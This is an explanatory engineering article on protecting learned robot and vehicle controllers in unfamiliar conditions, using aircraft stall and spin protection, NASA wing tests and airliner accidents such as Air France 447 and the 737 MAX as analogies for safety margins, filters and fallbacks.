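# Designing stall-resistant safety margins for learned controllers in unfamiliar conditions

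## Stalls, learned controllers and unfamiliar conditions

Many vehicles and robots take their steering, braking or motor commands from a learned control policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train on recorded data or in simulation to turn sensor readings into commands. Such a policy can work well in conditions like those of its training but issue unsafe commands when the surface, lighting or scene differs from anything in its data. Designers therefore keep the machine at some distance, called the safety margin, from the point where an accident becomes unavoidable. They must decide how large to make this margin and how to protect it against conditions that nobody foresaw. An older, related problem in aircraft design is how to protect wings against stalling.

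The term "stall-resistant" comes from aviation. An aircraft is stall-resistant if its design makes a stall hard to reach or mild when it happens, and engineers have measured this property in flight. The term is not established for learned controllers and applies to them only by analogy.

### How a wing stalls

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord, the straight line from its front edge to its rear edge. At small angles, lift increases in proportion to the angle. For thin wing sections well below the speed of sound, NASA's *Angle of Attack* gives the lift coefficient (lift with the effects of speed, air density and wing area divided out) as 2π times the angle in radians. The coefficient is therefore about 0.55 at 5 degrees and 1.1 at 10 degrees.

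As the angle of attack keeps increasing, lift stops rising in proportion to it because air flowing over the top of the wing begins to separate from the surface near the rear edge. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the separation point moves forward slowly at first, then quickly near the stall angle. Lift peaks at the critical angle, typically about 15 degrees, and then falls while drag rises. This is a stall. It is unrelated to the engine stopping, and a glider can stall too.

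Nothing in the straight part of the curve indicates that a peak is coming. The formula gives a lift coefficient of 2.2 at 20 degrees, but most wings have stalled by that angle. Engineers find the stall point in wind tunnels because it is very hard to calculate. According to NASA, they usually leave the lift plot blank beyond that point because the flow is too unsteady to measure well.

Pilots also tend to watch airspeed instead of angle of attack. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, the US aviation regulator's textbook for pilots, states that exceeding the critical angle causes a stall, and that low airspeed does not. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wings must carry twice the aircraft's weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the stalling speed rises by a factor of the square root of two, or 41 percent. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in straight flight therefore stalls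 at about 71 in the turn. Ice on the wing can lower the critical angle itself. A pilot who feels the aircraft sink and instinctively pulls the nose up increases the angle of attack and deepens the stall.

### The control loop, and how small errors grow

A learned policy works in a loop. Sensors take readings, the policy computes a command, and the actuators (motors, brakes, steering) carry it out. The machine moves, and the sensors read the new situation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides this loop into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A learned component can handle one of these stages or several. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a delivery drone that has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control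 with a household robot arm that uses a single network to map observations directly to actions.

Some policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, others by trial and error against a numerical reward, often in simulation. In both cases, the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of situations in the data, largely determines where the policy will be competent. A condition is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training distribution does not contain it, or contains it too rarely to learn from, although Sinha and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed precise definition. An OOD condition can lie outside the system's operating domain or within it. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe, whereas a rare European sign lies inside that domain but may still be missing from what the network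 learned.

A learned controller faces a harder problem than a network that labels photographs, because each command affects the next sensor reading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The demonstrator always gripped the object squarely, so the data don't include the view from a crooked grip. The policy's next action is therefore less accurate, and the view that follows is even less like the data. Low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success when the policy controls the robot.

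Suppose each step enlarges a deviation by a tenth. An error of one millimetre then becomes almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps a second. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such growth can occur even in stable machines, where disturbances die away on their own. They construct cases in which any smooth, deterministic policy that learns from demonstrations alone must have an error in operation that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

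They argue mainly that the same demonstrations can fit two different machines. Copying the expert closely stabilises one and destabilises the other, and the data are not enough to determine which one the policy is controlling. This is a worst-case result with stated exceptions. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, as can some that choose actions partly at random. Error growth also stays limited when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

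### Changed physics, changed sensing, new situations

In the misaligned grasp, the world is the same as it was in training, but the robot's own actions have taken it outside its training data. Conditions can also change from outside. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts such changes by which part of the interaction between machine and world is different. Three cases matter most to a designer.

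Ice under the wheels changes the physics. The road layout and camera image may match those seen in training, but the same brake command at the same speed now produces a different motion. In the notation of Wibowo and colleagues, ice changes p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. Wear can also change this probability, but slowly. Sinha and colleagues mention drone actuators that degrade until a learned model of the drone's motion becomes dangerously inaccurate.

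Glare changes the sensing. The tyres grip as before, but low sun washes out the lane markings, so the same state yields a different observation and p(o | s) changes. Hodge and colleagues' examples include a blurred camera, a degraded sensor mounting that vibrates, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit, which can produce a number that looks normal.

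A flooded road is a new kind of situation. The camera works and the car handles normally up to the water's edge, but no training example paired such a scene with a correct command. These gaps are hard to avoid because some situations are too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect data on.

One event can combine all three. Once the car is in the water, its grip changes and reflections disturb the camera. The distinction still matters, because coping with strange lighting is no evidence of how a policy will behave on ice. Labels also vary in the literature. Hodge and colleagues, for instance, call a change in tyre friction a "semantic" shift.

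### Why the commands can look normal

A policy network does arithmetic on its inputs, so one that steers a car outputs a steering angle for any image of the right size, whether the image shows a dry road or a flood. It has no output that means "unfamiliar" unless its designers add one.

Networks that classify images usually end with a step called softmax, which rescales the scores of the classes from training so that they add up to one. The rescaled scores resemble confidences, but they add up to one even when the picture shows none of those classes. Sinha and colleagues note that the result is often confidently wrong on OOD data.

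For robots, the corresponding idea is calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studies neural-network policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It defines calibration as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the reported confidence and Y = 1 means that the task succeeded. For example, 80 percent of the trials with a reported confidence of 80 percent should succeed. The paper finds that current policies are not calibrated in practice. Even a calibrated policy is calibrated only on average over a particular mix of trials, and its confidence can stop matching its success rate when the mix changes. *CalVLA* (2026) used task outcomes to shape a policy's confidence, which separated failures from successes better than several baselines did but lowered average task success.

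A deeper obstacle is that the readings may not contain the evidence at all. Clear ice can look like wet asphalt until a wheel slips. Wibowo and colleagues construct an example in which a robot starts on the left side of a room 70 percent of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, and a fault has mirrored the picture. The camera shows "left" in 70 percent of starts both before and after, so a check on those first observations alone would find no difference. The fault can be detected only when the robot moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

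### Margin, failure boundary and safe set

If the policy's output cannot serve as the alarm, the designer needs another way to tell how close the machine is to harm. For example, a car that is approaching a wall and can only brake needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, it needs 25 metres. If the car is closer than that at this speed, it will hit the wall whatever the policy commands.

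That point is on the failure boundary, the set of states beyond which nothing can prevent harm. The safe set consists of the states from which some available sequence of commands keeps the machine from ever crossing that boundary. If d is the distance to the wall, the car's safety margin is d − v²/2a, so a car 60 metres away has a margin of 35 metres. A margin variable is a quantity like this one, which the machine measures or computes to determine how much margin is left.

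If ice on the road reduces the available deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 200 metres. The car at 60 metres is then already 140 metres past the boundary, although its speedometer reading is the same and its camera picture may be too.

Aircraft rules express margins in several units. The handbook's stall margin is the number of degrees between the current angle of attack and the critical one, which it calls "invisible" to a pilot without a dedicated indicator. For large transport aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) uses knots and seconds. Under specified test conditions, the stall warning must come at least three knots or three percent of airspeed, whichever is greater, above a reference stall speed. In icing, a pilot who begins to recover three seconds after the warning starts must still be able to prevent the stall. Stall speed also changes with the aircraft's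 configuration, so the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) for smaller aircraft require a separate stall speed for each configuration in normal use, from take-off to landing.

Designers treat the critical angle as a cautious limit, set well before the point where recovery becomes impossible. It is not strictly a failure boundary, because a pilot with enough height can recover from most stalls by losing some altitude, though the same stall just above the runway may leave no room to recover.

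### Five kinds of protection

A designer can do five things about a stall, or about its counterpart in a machine with a learned policy.

| Protection | In an aircraft | With a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Make it unreachable | Elevator travel too small to raise the wing to its critical angle | A motor too weak to drive the machine faster than it can safely stop |
| Make it mild | A wing that loses lift gradually while the nose drops by itself | A light, padded robot arm that does little damage on contact |
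| Warn | A horn, or a stick shaker that vibrates the control column | An alarm to an operator when the margin runs low |
| Intervene | A stick pusher, which forces the nose down | A component that replaces an unsafe command |
| Recover | The pilot lowers the nose and restores normal flight | A simple controller that brings the machine to a stop |

Measures that make the failure unreachable or mild are usually built-in limits, passive or structural features that restrict what the machine can do whatever the policy commands. They work whether or not anything has recognised the condition. A delivery robot whose motor cannot exceed 6 km/h needs less than 20 centimetres to stop on the dry asphalt of the earlier example and about 1.4 metres on the ice. If it always keeps two metres clear, it can stop on either surface without detecting the ice. However, the limit also keeps it slow on a dry, empty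 road.

A warning helps only if someone receives it with enough time and skill to act. That is a reasonable assumption in a cockpit but a doubtful one for a robot that works alone. Aviation rules do not rely on warnings alone either. For smaller aircraft, *Stall characteristics, stall warning, and spins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires both a clear and distinctive warning and a stall that remains controllable.

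A safety filter intervenes between the policy and the actuators, passing safe commands and changing unsafe ones. It barely reduces performance while the policy behaves well, since it acts only near the boundary, but it needs a sound estimate of the boundary's location. A filter that assumes dry asphalt would calculate a 35-metre margin for the car on ice and let it drive on. The filter may itself be a trained model, called a learned safety filter. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes one that can be added to any policy and steers the machine back towards situations like those in its training data.

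A fallback controller handles recovery. It is a simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the policy's commands are unacceptable. In runtime assurance, a monitor and a verified fallback keep an unverified controller safe in operation. The weak point of this arrangement is common-mode failure, where one cause disables both the controller and its protection. For example, if the policy, monitor and fallback all depend on one camera, glare can make all three fail at once.

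## How aircraft are protected against stalls, and how well it has worked

Designers of small aircraft rely mainly on shaping the wing so that it stalls late and gently, because the wing keeps its shape even when sensors and computers fail. They also add a simple stall warning. Airliners depend more on angle-of-attack sensors and on devices that warn the pilots or move the controls. Decades of flight tests and accidents provide evidence about both approaches.

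### Keeping the wing tips flying

A stall is most dangerous when one wing loses lift before the other and the aircraft rolls. In normal flight, an effect called roll damping makes a roll die out. As a wing drops, its angle of attack increases, and so does its lift, which resists the roll. If an aircraft with a 10.8-metre wingspan flies at 60 knots and rolls at 30 degrees a second, the tip of the dropping wing moves down at 2.8 metres a second, and its angle of attack increases by about 5 degrees.

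Past the critical angle, those 5 degrees reduce the lift instead. The dropping wing then drops faster and the roll sustains itself. This can lead to a spin, which is a steep, turning descent with the wing stalled. The outer parts of the wing matter most because they move fastest in a roll and have the most leverage. They also carry the ailerons, the hinged surfaces the pilot uses to control roll.

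One traditional remedy is washout, a slight twist in the wing that sets the tip at a smaller angle than the root. The root stalls first, and its separated flow shakes the aircraft while the tips still provide lift and roll damping. *Flight Investigation of the Effects of an Outboard Wing-Leading-Edge Modification* (Stough, DiCarlo and Patton, 1987) describes a Piper Arrow, a four-seat light aircraft, with three degrees of washout, from plus 2 degrees at the root to minus 1 degree at the tip.

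In the late 1970s, NASA engineers developed a second measure, the drooped outboard leading edge. They fitted the outer wing with a glove that extended its front edge slightly forward and curved it downward. The inner end of the glove stopped abruptly, leaving a step. According to NASA's *Concept to Reality*, a history of the agency's work on civil aircraft, air swirling off this step keeps the stalled flow of the inner wing from spreading outward. When the engineers smoothed the step with a fairing, the benefit disappeared, first in the wind tunnel and later in flight.

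The droop has no sensors or moving parts. Earlier devices, such as slots and slats along the leading edge, also improved stall behaviour, but they added cost, maintenance and drag, and some made spins worse. The Arrow's outer wing stalled at 20 degrees before the modification and at 36 degrees after it. The engineers had taped short tufts of yarn to the wing and filmed them from the cabin, so they could see the change directly.

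### A margin measured in degrees

A late stall at the tips protects an aircraft only if the aircraft cannot reach the new, higher angle. Stough, DiCarlo and Stewart (1983), in *Wing Modification for Increased Spin Resistance*, therefore expressed spin resistance as a difference between two angles:

margin = (angle at which the outer wing stalls) − (largest angle the outer wing can reach)

The second angle depends on the aircraft's balance, its engine power and the momentum of an abrupt manoeuvre, as well as on the controls. The 1987 report on the Arrow starts with the angle at which the aircraft settles with the pitch control fully back, then adds the effects of the other three. If, for example, all these together could bring the outer wing to 30 degrees, the original Arrow would have a margin of minus 10 degrees and the modified one a margin of plus 6.

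Designers can also widen the margin by lowering the largest angle the aircraft can reach. The designers of the Ercoupe, a spin-proof light aircraft, did this by limiting how far the controls could move and allowing only a narrow range of balance. Some aircraft have a small wing ahead of the main one, called a canard, which stalls first and lets the nose drop before the main wing reaches its critical angle. These choices limit what the aircraft can carry or how it can manoeuvre, but designers can use the formula to trade one feature against another. For example, if a stronger engine reduces the margin, a stricter limit on rearward loading can restore some of it.

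The formula was a useful but rough predictor of spins. With the engine idling, it predicted that the modified Arrow would be at risk of spinning once its centre of gravity lay farther back than about 28 percent of the wing's average chord. The pilots tested positions as far back as 32 percent and never produced a spin at idle. In many manoeuvres the outer wing briefly exceeded its stall angle without the aircraft spinning, so how long the wing stays beyond that angle probably matters as well as how far beyond it goes.

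### What happened when pilots tried to spin

NASA tested the droop on four light aircraft. Test pilots tried to spin each one with both the original and the modified wing. They slowed it to the stall, held the pitch control back and applied full rudder, using various aileron positions, power settings and loadings.

| Aircraft | Original wing | Spins before modification | Spins after modification |
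|---|---|---|---|
| Grumman American Yankee | Rectangular, untwisted | 185 of 193 attempts (96%) | 0 of 31 |
| Beechcraft Musketeer | Rectangular, twisted | 127 of 129 (98%) | 7 of 134 (5%) |
| Piper Arrow | Tapered, twisted | 173 of 209 (83%) | 13 of 244 (5%) |
| Cessna Skyhawk | Tapered, twisted | 97 of 164 (59%) | 0 of 36 |

Across the four aircraft, the share of attempts that ended in a spin fell from 84 percent to 4.5 percent. Washout (wing twist) alone gave little protection when the pilot was trying to spin. The Musketeer, which has a twisted wing, spun as readily as the Yankee, which does not. Deliberate spin attempts are a harsher test than ordinary flying, where washout is mainly meant to make accidental stalls gentle.

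The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the Yankee's 31 attempts had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would be compatible with a true spin rate of up to about 9 percent. Test conditions also differed before and after the modification. Pilots flew the original Arrow at only one balance position but the modified one at several, including some outside its approved limits.

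All 13 spins of the modified Arrow came at maximum power with the flaps retracted. From straight and level flight, the pilots could spin it only when it was overweight or its centre of gravity was too far back. With the centre of gravity near the approved rear limit, they spun it from a 30-degree banked turn. Otherwise, spinning it within the limits required a zoom, which a pilot seems unlikely to perform by accident. The pilots dived to gain speed, pulled up steeply and applied pro-spin controls as the aircraft stalled with its nose high.

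In one spin, the modified Arrow did not respond to the recovery controls, and the crew had to release a parachute attached to the tail. The centre of gravity was far behind the approved limit on that flight. The pilots never flew the original Arrow loaded that way, so no one knows whether it would have recovered.

Another abnormal loading, with 30 gallons more fuel in the right wing than in the left, did not make the modified aircraft any easier to spin. The droop worked whether or not anyone noticed the imbalance, but only while weight, balance and power stayed within a certain range. A built-in limit can therefore still fail when conditions take the aircraft outside the range where the limit physically works.

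The droop did not measurably increase drag in cruise, but it did at the higher lift coefficients of slower flight. With the flaps fully down and the engine idling, the modified Arrow stalled so mildly that the pilots noticed no warning, though they could still control the aircraft easily.

### Resisting a spin or recovering from one

Until 1991, US rules gave designers of light aircraft little reason to build a spin-resistant wing. A manufacturer could prove that the aircraft was incapable of spinning, but this was so demanding that almost no one tried. The alternative was to show that the aircraft recovered from a one-turn spin, which required an aircraft that would spin.

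In a 2003 article, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) examined 465 fatal stall accidents over ten years and found that in almost 80 percent of them the stall began less than 1,000 feet above the ground. AOPA estimated that recovering from even the start of a spin loses 1,000 to 1,500 feet at best, so most of these pilots could not have recovered however well they flew. The FAA reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,700 stall and spin accidents, 93 percent of which happened at or below the height at which aircraft circle an airfield before landing.

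In 1991 the FAA added a third option, certification as spin-resistant. The test, as AOPA reproduced it, has three parts:

- The pilot holds the pitch control against its rear stop. Using ailerons and rudder, the pilot must be able to keep the wings within 15 degrees of level and to roll from a 30-degree bank on one side to a 30-degree bank on the other.
- The pilot slows the aircraft by about one knot a second until the pitch control reaches the stop, then applies full rudder for seven seconds or until the aircraft has turned through 360 degrees. A full turn must take at least four seconds. The pilot repeats this with the ailerons deflected against the turn. Afterwards the aircraft must respond at once to normal control movements.
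- The aircraft must also pass while flying slightly sideways, as it might in a badly flown turn.

The test assumes that the pilot will do the wrong thing for several seconds. In *Spin resistance evaluation of a light airplane* (1987), Stough, Decarlo and Patton reported that a light aircraft met a proposed version of these criteria with the modified leading edge but would have failed without it. The Skyhawk, the only high-wing aircraft of the four, was harder to bring up to standard. In *Investigations of Modifications to Improve the Spin Resistance* (1989), Manuel, DiCarlo and colleagues tested a high-wing light aircraft with both the droop and an extra fin under the tail. Its spin resistance improved greatly, but it still missed some of the criteria. The 36 failed attempts to spin the Skyhawk therefore did not show that such an aircraft would pass.

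Making an aircraft more resistant to spins can make recovery from a spin harder. If the wingtips don't stall until 36 degrees, the aircraft has to reach a very high angle of attack before it spins. The modified Arrow's few spins were at higher angles than the original's, and Stough and his colleagues warned that such spins might be harder to stop. For this reason, one company planning a training aircraft considered two interchangeable leading edges, one with a small droop for teaching students to enter and recover from spins, and one with a larger droop for flying without worrying about them. It cancelled the project before production.

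Cirrus, a US manufacturer, met the same problem with the SR20, which the FAA approved in 1998, and the later SR22. Both have a drooped outer wing. *Spin Resistance Development for Small Airplanes* (Stough and DiCarlo, 2000) reports that the SR20 met only some of the requirements for a spin-resistant aircraft. Cirrus had already decided to fit a rocket-deployed parachute large enough to lower the entire aircraft. The company offered the parachute, together with the wing's gentler stall, as an equivalent level of safety, and the FAA waived the requirement to recover from a one-turn spin.

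### The Cirrus accident record

Spins still happened. In 2002 two pilots took an SR22 they had owned for less than a week through a series of steep manoeuvres. Witnesses saw it spin into the ground, and radar showed it losing more than 2,400 feet in under 30 seconds. The pilot's handbook said to deploy the parachute immediately in a spin and that this required at least 920 feet of height, which the pilots had. No witness mentioned seeing a parachute open. The parachute's rocket had fired, but investigators could not tell at first whether the pilots had pulled the handle or the fire after the crash had set it off.

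The early record overall disappointed people who had expected a safer aircraft. Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus at 25* gives 1.6 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours, from the magazine's 2012 review, against an average of 1.2 for general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. Pilots were dying without trying to use the parachute in situations where it might have saved them.

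In 2012 Cirrus and its owners' association stopped teaching the parachute as a last resort and began teaching it as a first response to an emergency. Kirby (2020), in *Social Acceptance of Increased Usage of the Ballistic Parachute System*, compared US accidents before and after that change. In accidents that began at least 500 feet above the ground, high enough for the parachute to work, pilots used it 37 percent of the time up to 2012 and 77 percent of the time from 2013 to 2018. About 4 percent of accidents were fatal when pilots used the parachute at such heights, compared with 63 percent when they did not.

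*Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident* (Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson, 2017) covers 268 crashes at all heights. Eight of the 57 crashes in which the parachute was used were fatal, compared with 82 of the 211 in which it was not. The odds of a fatal crash were therefore almost four times as high without the parachute, and 13 times as high after adjustment for other factors. Neither study could assign pilots to use the parachute or not, and those who pulled the handle had at least recognised an emergency, so the parachute itself may account for less of the difference than these figures suggest.

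One weak point was that pilots had to recognize the emergency themselves. Kirby found that they were much less likely to use the parachute when their own error had caused the emergency than when part of the aircraft had failed. A pilot who has misjudged a turn may also misjudge how bad the situation has become, so a fallback that depends on the pilot's decision can fail for the same reason.

The fatal accident rate fell after the training changed. The owners' association put it at 0.78 per 100,000 hours for the three years to 2017, about level with or slightly below the general aviation average, though Aviation Consumer could not confirm the figure independently. Durden (2025) counted six fatal SR22 accidents worldwide in 2024 and none in the SR20, from a fleet of more than 10,000, but could not calculate a rate because Cirrus would not release its figure for hours flown. The general aviation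 rate has since fallen to a provisional 0.61 for 2025, according to GAJSC (2026), a US safety committee.

The wing's effect cannot be separated out from these numbers, because accident databases do not count the spins that never happened and stalls cause only some fatal accidents. Aviation Consumer still found stall and spin accidents among Cirrus aircraft, including several in the last turn before landing. The wing was the same before and after 2012, so something else must have caused the improvement, and the timing suggests it was the new training. NASA's tests are good evidence that the droop resists spins, but they did not measure how many lives it would save.

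### Shakers, pushers and computer limits

Airliners usually measure the angle of attack with small vanes on the sides of the nose, which line up with the passing air. When the angle gets too close to the stall, a computer starts the stick shaker. The pilots feel the vibration even if they are looking elsewhere, but they still have to lower the nose themselves.

Some aircraft also have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward if the angle of attack keeps rising. It is most useful on aircraft with the tailplane on top of the fin. In a deep stall, the wing's turbulent wake can cover such a tail and leave the elevator too weak to bring the nose down. According to *Spin Resistance*, an online edition of a NASA chapter, designers fitted pushers to some of these airliners to keep them from entering a deep stall.

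Flight envelope protection goes further. On an Airbus with electronic controls, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall angle even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. They act as a safety filter, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. Military fighters have similar limits, and the F-16 also has a system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground.

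NASA and two universities tried automatic angle-of-attack limits on light aircraft in the 1970s. The limits prevented stalls very effectively, but their cost, maintenance and certification put manufacturers off, and no personal aircraft of the 1990s used them. The droop cost far less and had no sensor that could fail. Three airliner cases show how much sensor failure can matter. In each, the trouble began with bad sensor data, and the computers followed fixed rules written by engineers rather than using neural networks.

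### Air France 447: protection lost

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report. The aircraft had three probes so that one could fail safely, but the ice affected all three together. The airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which removed the aircraft's automatic limit on the angle of attack.

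The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and entered a stall, as the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute of the first fault, but the automatic limit did not come back. The crew never identified the stall, and the pilot continued to pull back for most of the descent. All 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the ocean, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

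The stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. The stall was by then so deep that the measured airspeed repeatedly fell below this value. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but when the pilot briefly did so, the speed reading became valid again and the warning restarted. Wrongly raising the nose made the warning stop.

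The pilots also had no display of the angle of attack, although the aircraft measured it. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring one. Because the crew had flown for years with automatic protection, they had little practice at high altitude without it, and they lost that protection when they needed it.

### Qantas 72: protection triggered wrongly

On 7 October 2008 another A330 was cruising safely at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers pitched the nose down without a command from the pilots. People and objects that were not strapped down hit the cabin ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report in 2011 traced the event to one of the three units that supplied flight data to the control computers. That unit had begun to send short bursts of false values,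 including angles of attack of about 50 degrees.

The computers had a defence against this kind of fault. They compared the values from the three units, and if one differed markedly from the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This method dealt with single spikes and most repeated ones. However, if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers could accept it as genuine. They then moved the elevators to push the nose down, as they would in a real and severe approach to a stall.

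The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flying hours on the A330 and the related A340. An evaluation based on ordinary operation would almost certainly have missed the flaw, which depended on the timing between two faults and not on anything about the flight. Airbus later redesigned the method. Investigators never established what triggered the unit's fault.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor, repeated commands

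The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. At high angles of attack the engines generate lift, which tends to raise the nose and makes the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

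MCAS used the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain countered with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The same false reading kept the captain's stick shaker running for almost the entire flight and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crew had several apparent problems to deal with at once.

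A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, moved the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that any crew would counter an unwanted MCAS activation within a few seconds. In March 2019 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew also used the cut-off switches but could not regain control, and 157 people died.

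Boeing presented MCAS as a handling aid, an extension of software that already adjusted the stabiliser at low speeds, and it was not certified as a stall protection system. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, questioned that classification, arguing that MCAS could count as stall protection, depending on how the aircraft would stall without it. The classification influenced how closely regulators examined the system and how severe a failure Boeing had to assume.

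Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required changes to MCAS. It now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ too much. It can act only once each time that angle rises, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. A single bad sensor should therefore no longer cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. If the sensors disagree, though, the pilots have to fly without MCAS, much as the crew of Air France 447 had to fly without automatic stall protection when their airspeed readings disagreed.

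## Choosing what to measure and how much margin to keep

Stall protection works partly because engineers can measure a single quantity, the angle of attack, that shows how close a wing is to stalling. Designers protecting a learned policy have to find a comparable quantity for their machine, then decide how much margin to keep between it and its limit.

### Measuring outside the model

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York distinguish between extrinsic and intrinsic controls on AI systems. Extrinsic controls use physical quantities that engineers can measure without looking inside the model. The York group's example is a stall margin for an AI-flown drone. Intrinsic controls work inside the model, for example by retraining the network or making it stop when its own confidence is low.

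Safety engineers traditionally rank controls by how little they depend on things going right in an emergency. Removing the hazard ranks highest, followed by a design that limits the harm, then automatic safety devices, then warnings, and finally training and procedures. Engineers can use a physical margin to design controls at every level, from sizing the drone's elevator to setting an alarm on the ground. A network's confidence is available only while the network is running, so it can trigger a device or an alarm but cannot help engineers size the elevator.

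A physical quantity also keeps its meaning in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a network's confidence can become miscalibrated. A wing ten degrees below its critical angle is not stalled, even if the network's training data included no clouds like the ones ahead. Physical measurements can still be wrong, as those from the angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX were, but engineers know how to test a sensor and compare it with a second one.

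### Margin variables for four machines

A useful margin variable changes early enough for the machine to respond before harm occurs. The machine must be able to measure it, and the designer must know which value marks the limit.

| Machine | Harm | Margin variable | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Hitting an obstacle | Distance to the obstacle minus stopping distance | The grip of the road |
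| Robot arm | Striking a person | Gap to the person minus the distance the two can close before the arm stops | The person's top speed |
| Legged robot | Falling over | Distance from the "capture point" to the edge of the feet | Firm ground that does not slip |
| Winged drone | Stalling | Critical angle minus angle of attack | A clean wing without ice |

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 64 centimetres and the arm 25, so the arm must start reacting while the gap is still at least 89 centimetres. With a gap of 1.2 metres, its margin is 31 centimetres.

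The capture point is the spot on the ground where a legged robot must place its foot to come to rest. In a common simplified model, it lies v√(h/g) ahead of the robot's centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.8 metres and the robot sways forward at 0.3 metres per second, the capture point is 8.6 centimetres ahead. If the toes are 12 centimetres ahead, the margin is 3.4 centimetres. A push that raises the speed to 0.5 metres per second moves the capture point beyond the toes. The robot must then take a step, but it has not yet fallen, so this limit, like the critical angle of a wing, comes before the true failure boundary.

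A drone held up only by rotors has no wing to stall. One margin variable for it is its height minus the height it needs to stop a descent. If its rotors can lift 1.5 times its weight, it can stop a descent of 5 metres per second in about 2.5 metres. If a weak battery reduces the lift to 1.2 times its weight, it needs 6.4 metres.

Unfamiliar conditions can break the assumption behind each of these variables, and sometimes the machine cannot measure the variable at all. Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ELLIPSE*, studied a stair-climbing robot that uses a laser scanner. The scanner can miss glass and hollow handrails, so the robot may be unable to measure its distance to the edge of the stairs, an obvious margin variable. On a narrow landing, even a small mistake in the robot's planned path can have severe consequences.

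For some tasks, nobody knows a suitable variable to measure. A household robot tidying a kitchen might put a plastic bowl on a hot hob, store bleach in a drinks bottle or throw away someone's medicine, all while moving slowly, gripping gently and staying clear of people. A designer can add a temperature limit for the hob, but that wouldn't stop the robot from storing bleach in a drinks bottle. The harm depends on what the objects are and how people will use them, and no measured quantity falls steadily as the robot gets closer to a mistake. Margins can still protect people from the robot's movements, but the choice of what to do with each object needs some other safeguard.

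### Distance to harm and distance from the training data

Researchers also use "distance" for how far an input lies from the training data. This is a different quantity from the physical margin.

A delivery robot might cross an empty square the morning after a festival, when coloured paper covers the ground and the camera image looks like nothing in its training data. There is still little risk of harm, because the robot moves at walking pace and the nearest object is 50 metres away.

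A car following a lorry at 30 metres per second with a gap of 10 metres would cover that gap in a third of a second if the lorry hit something and stopped dead. If the car's policy learned from human drivers who often followed too closely, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag this scene, because similar scenes were common in training.

Distance from the data is a reason to doubt the policy's commands, while the physical margin measures how much room remains if they are wrong. The robot in the square has time to stop and ask for help. The car must drop back at once, even though the scene is familiar.

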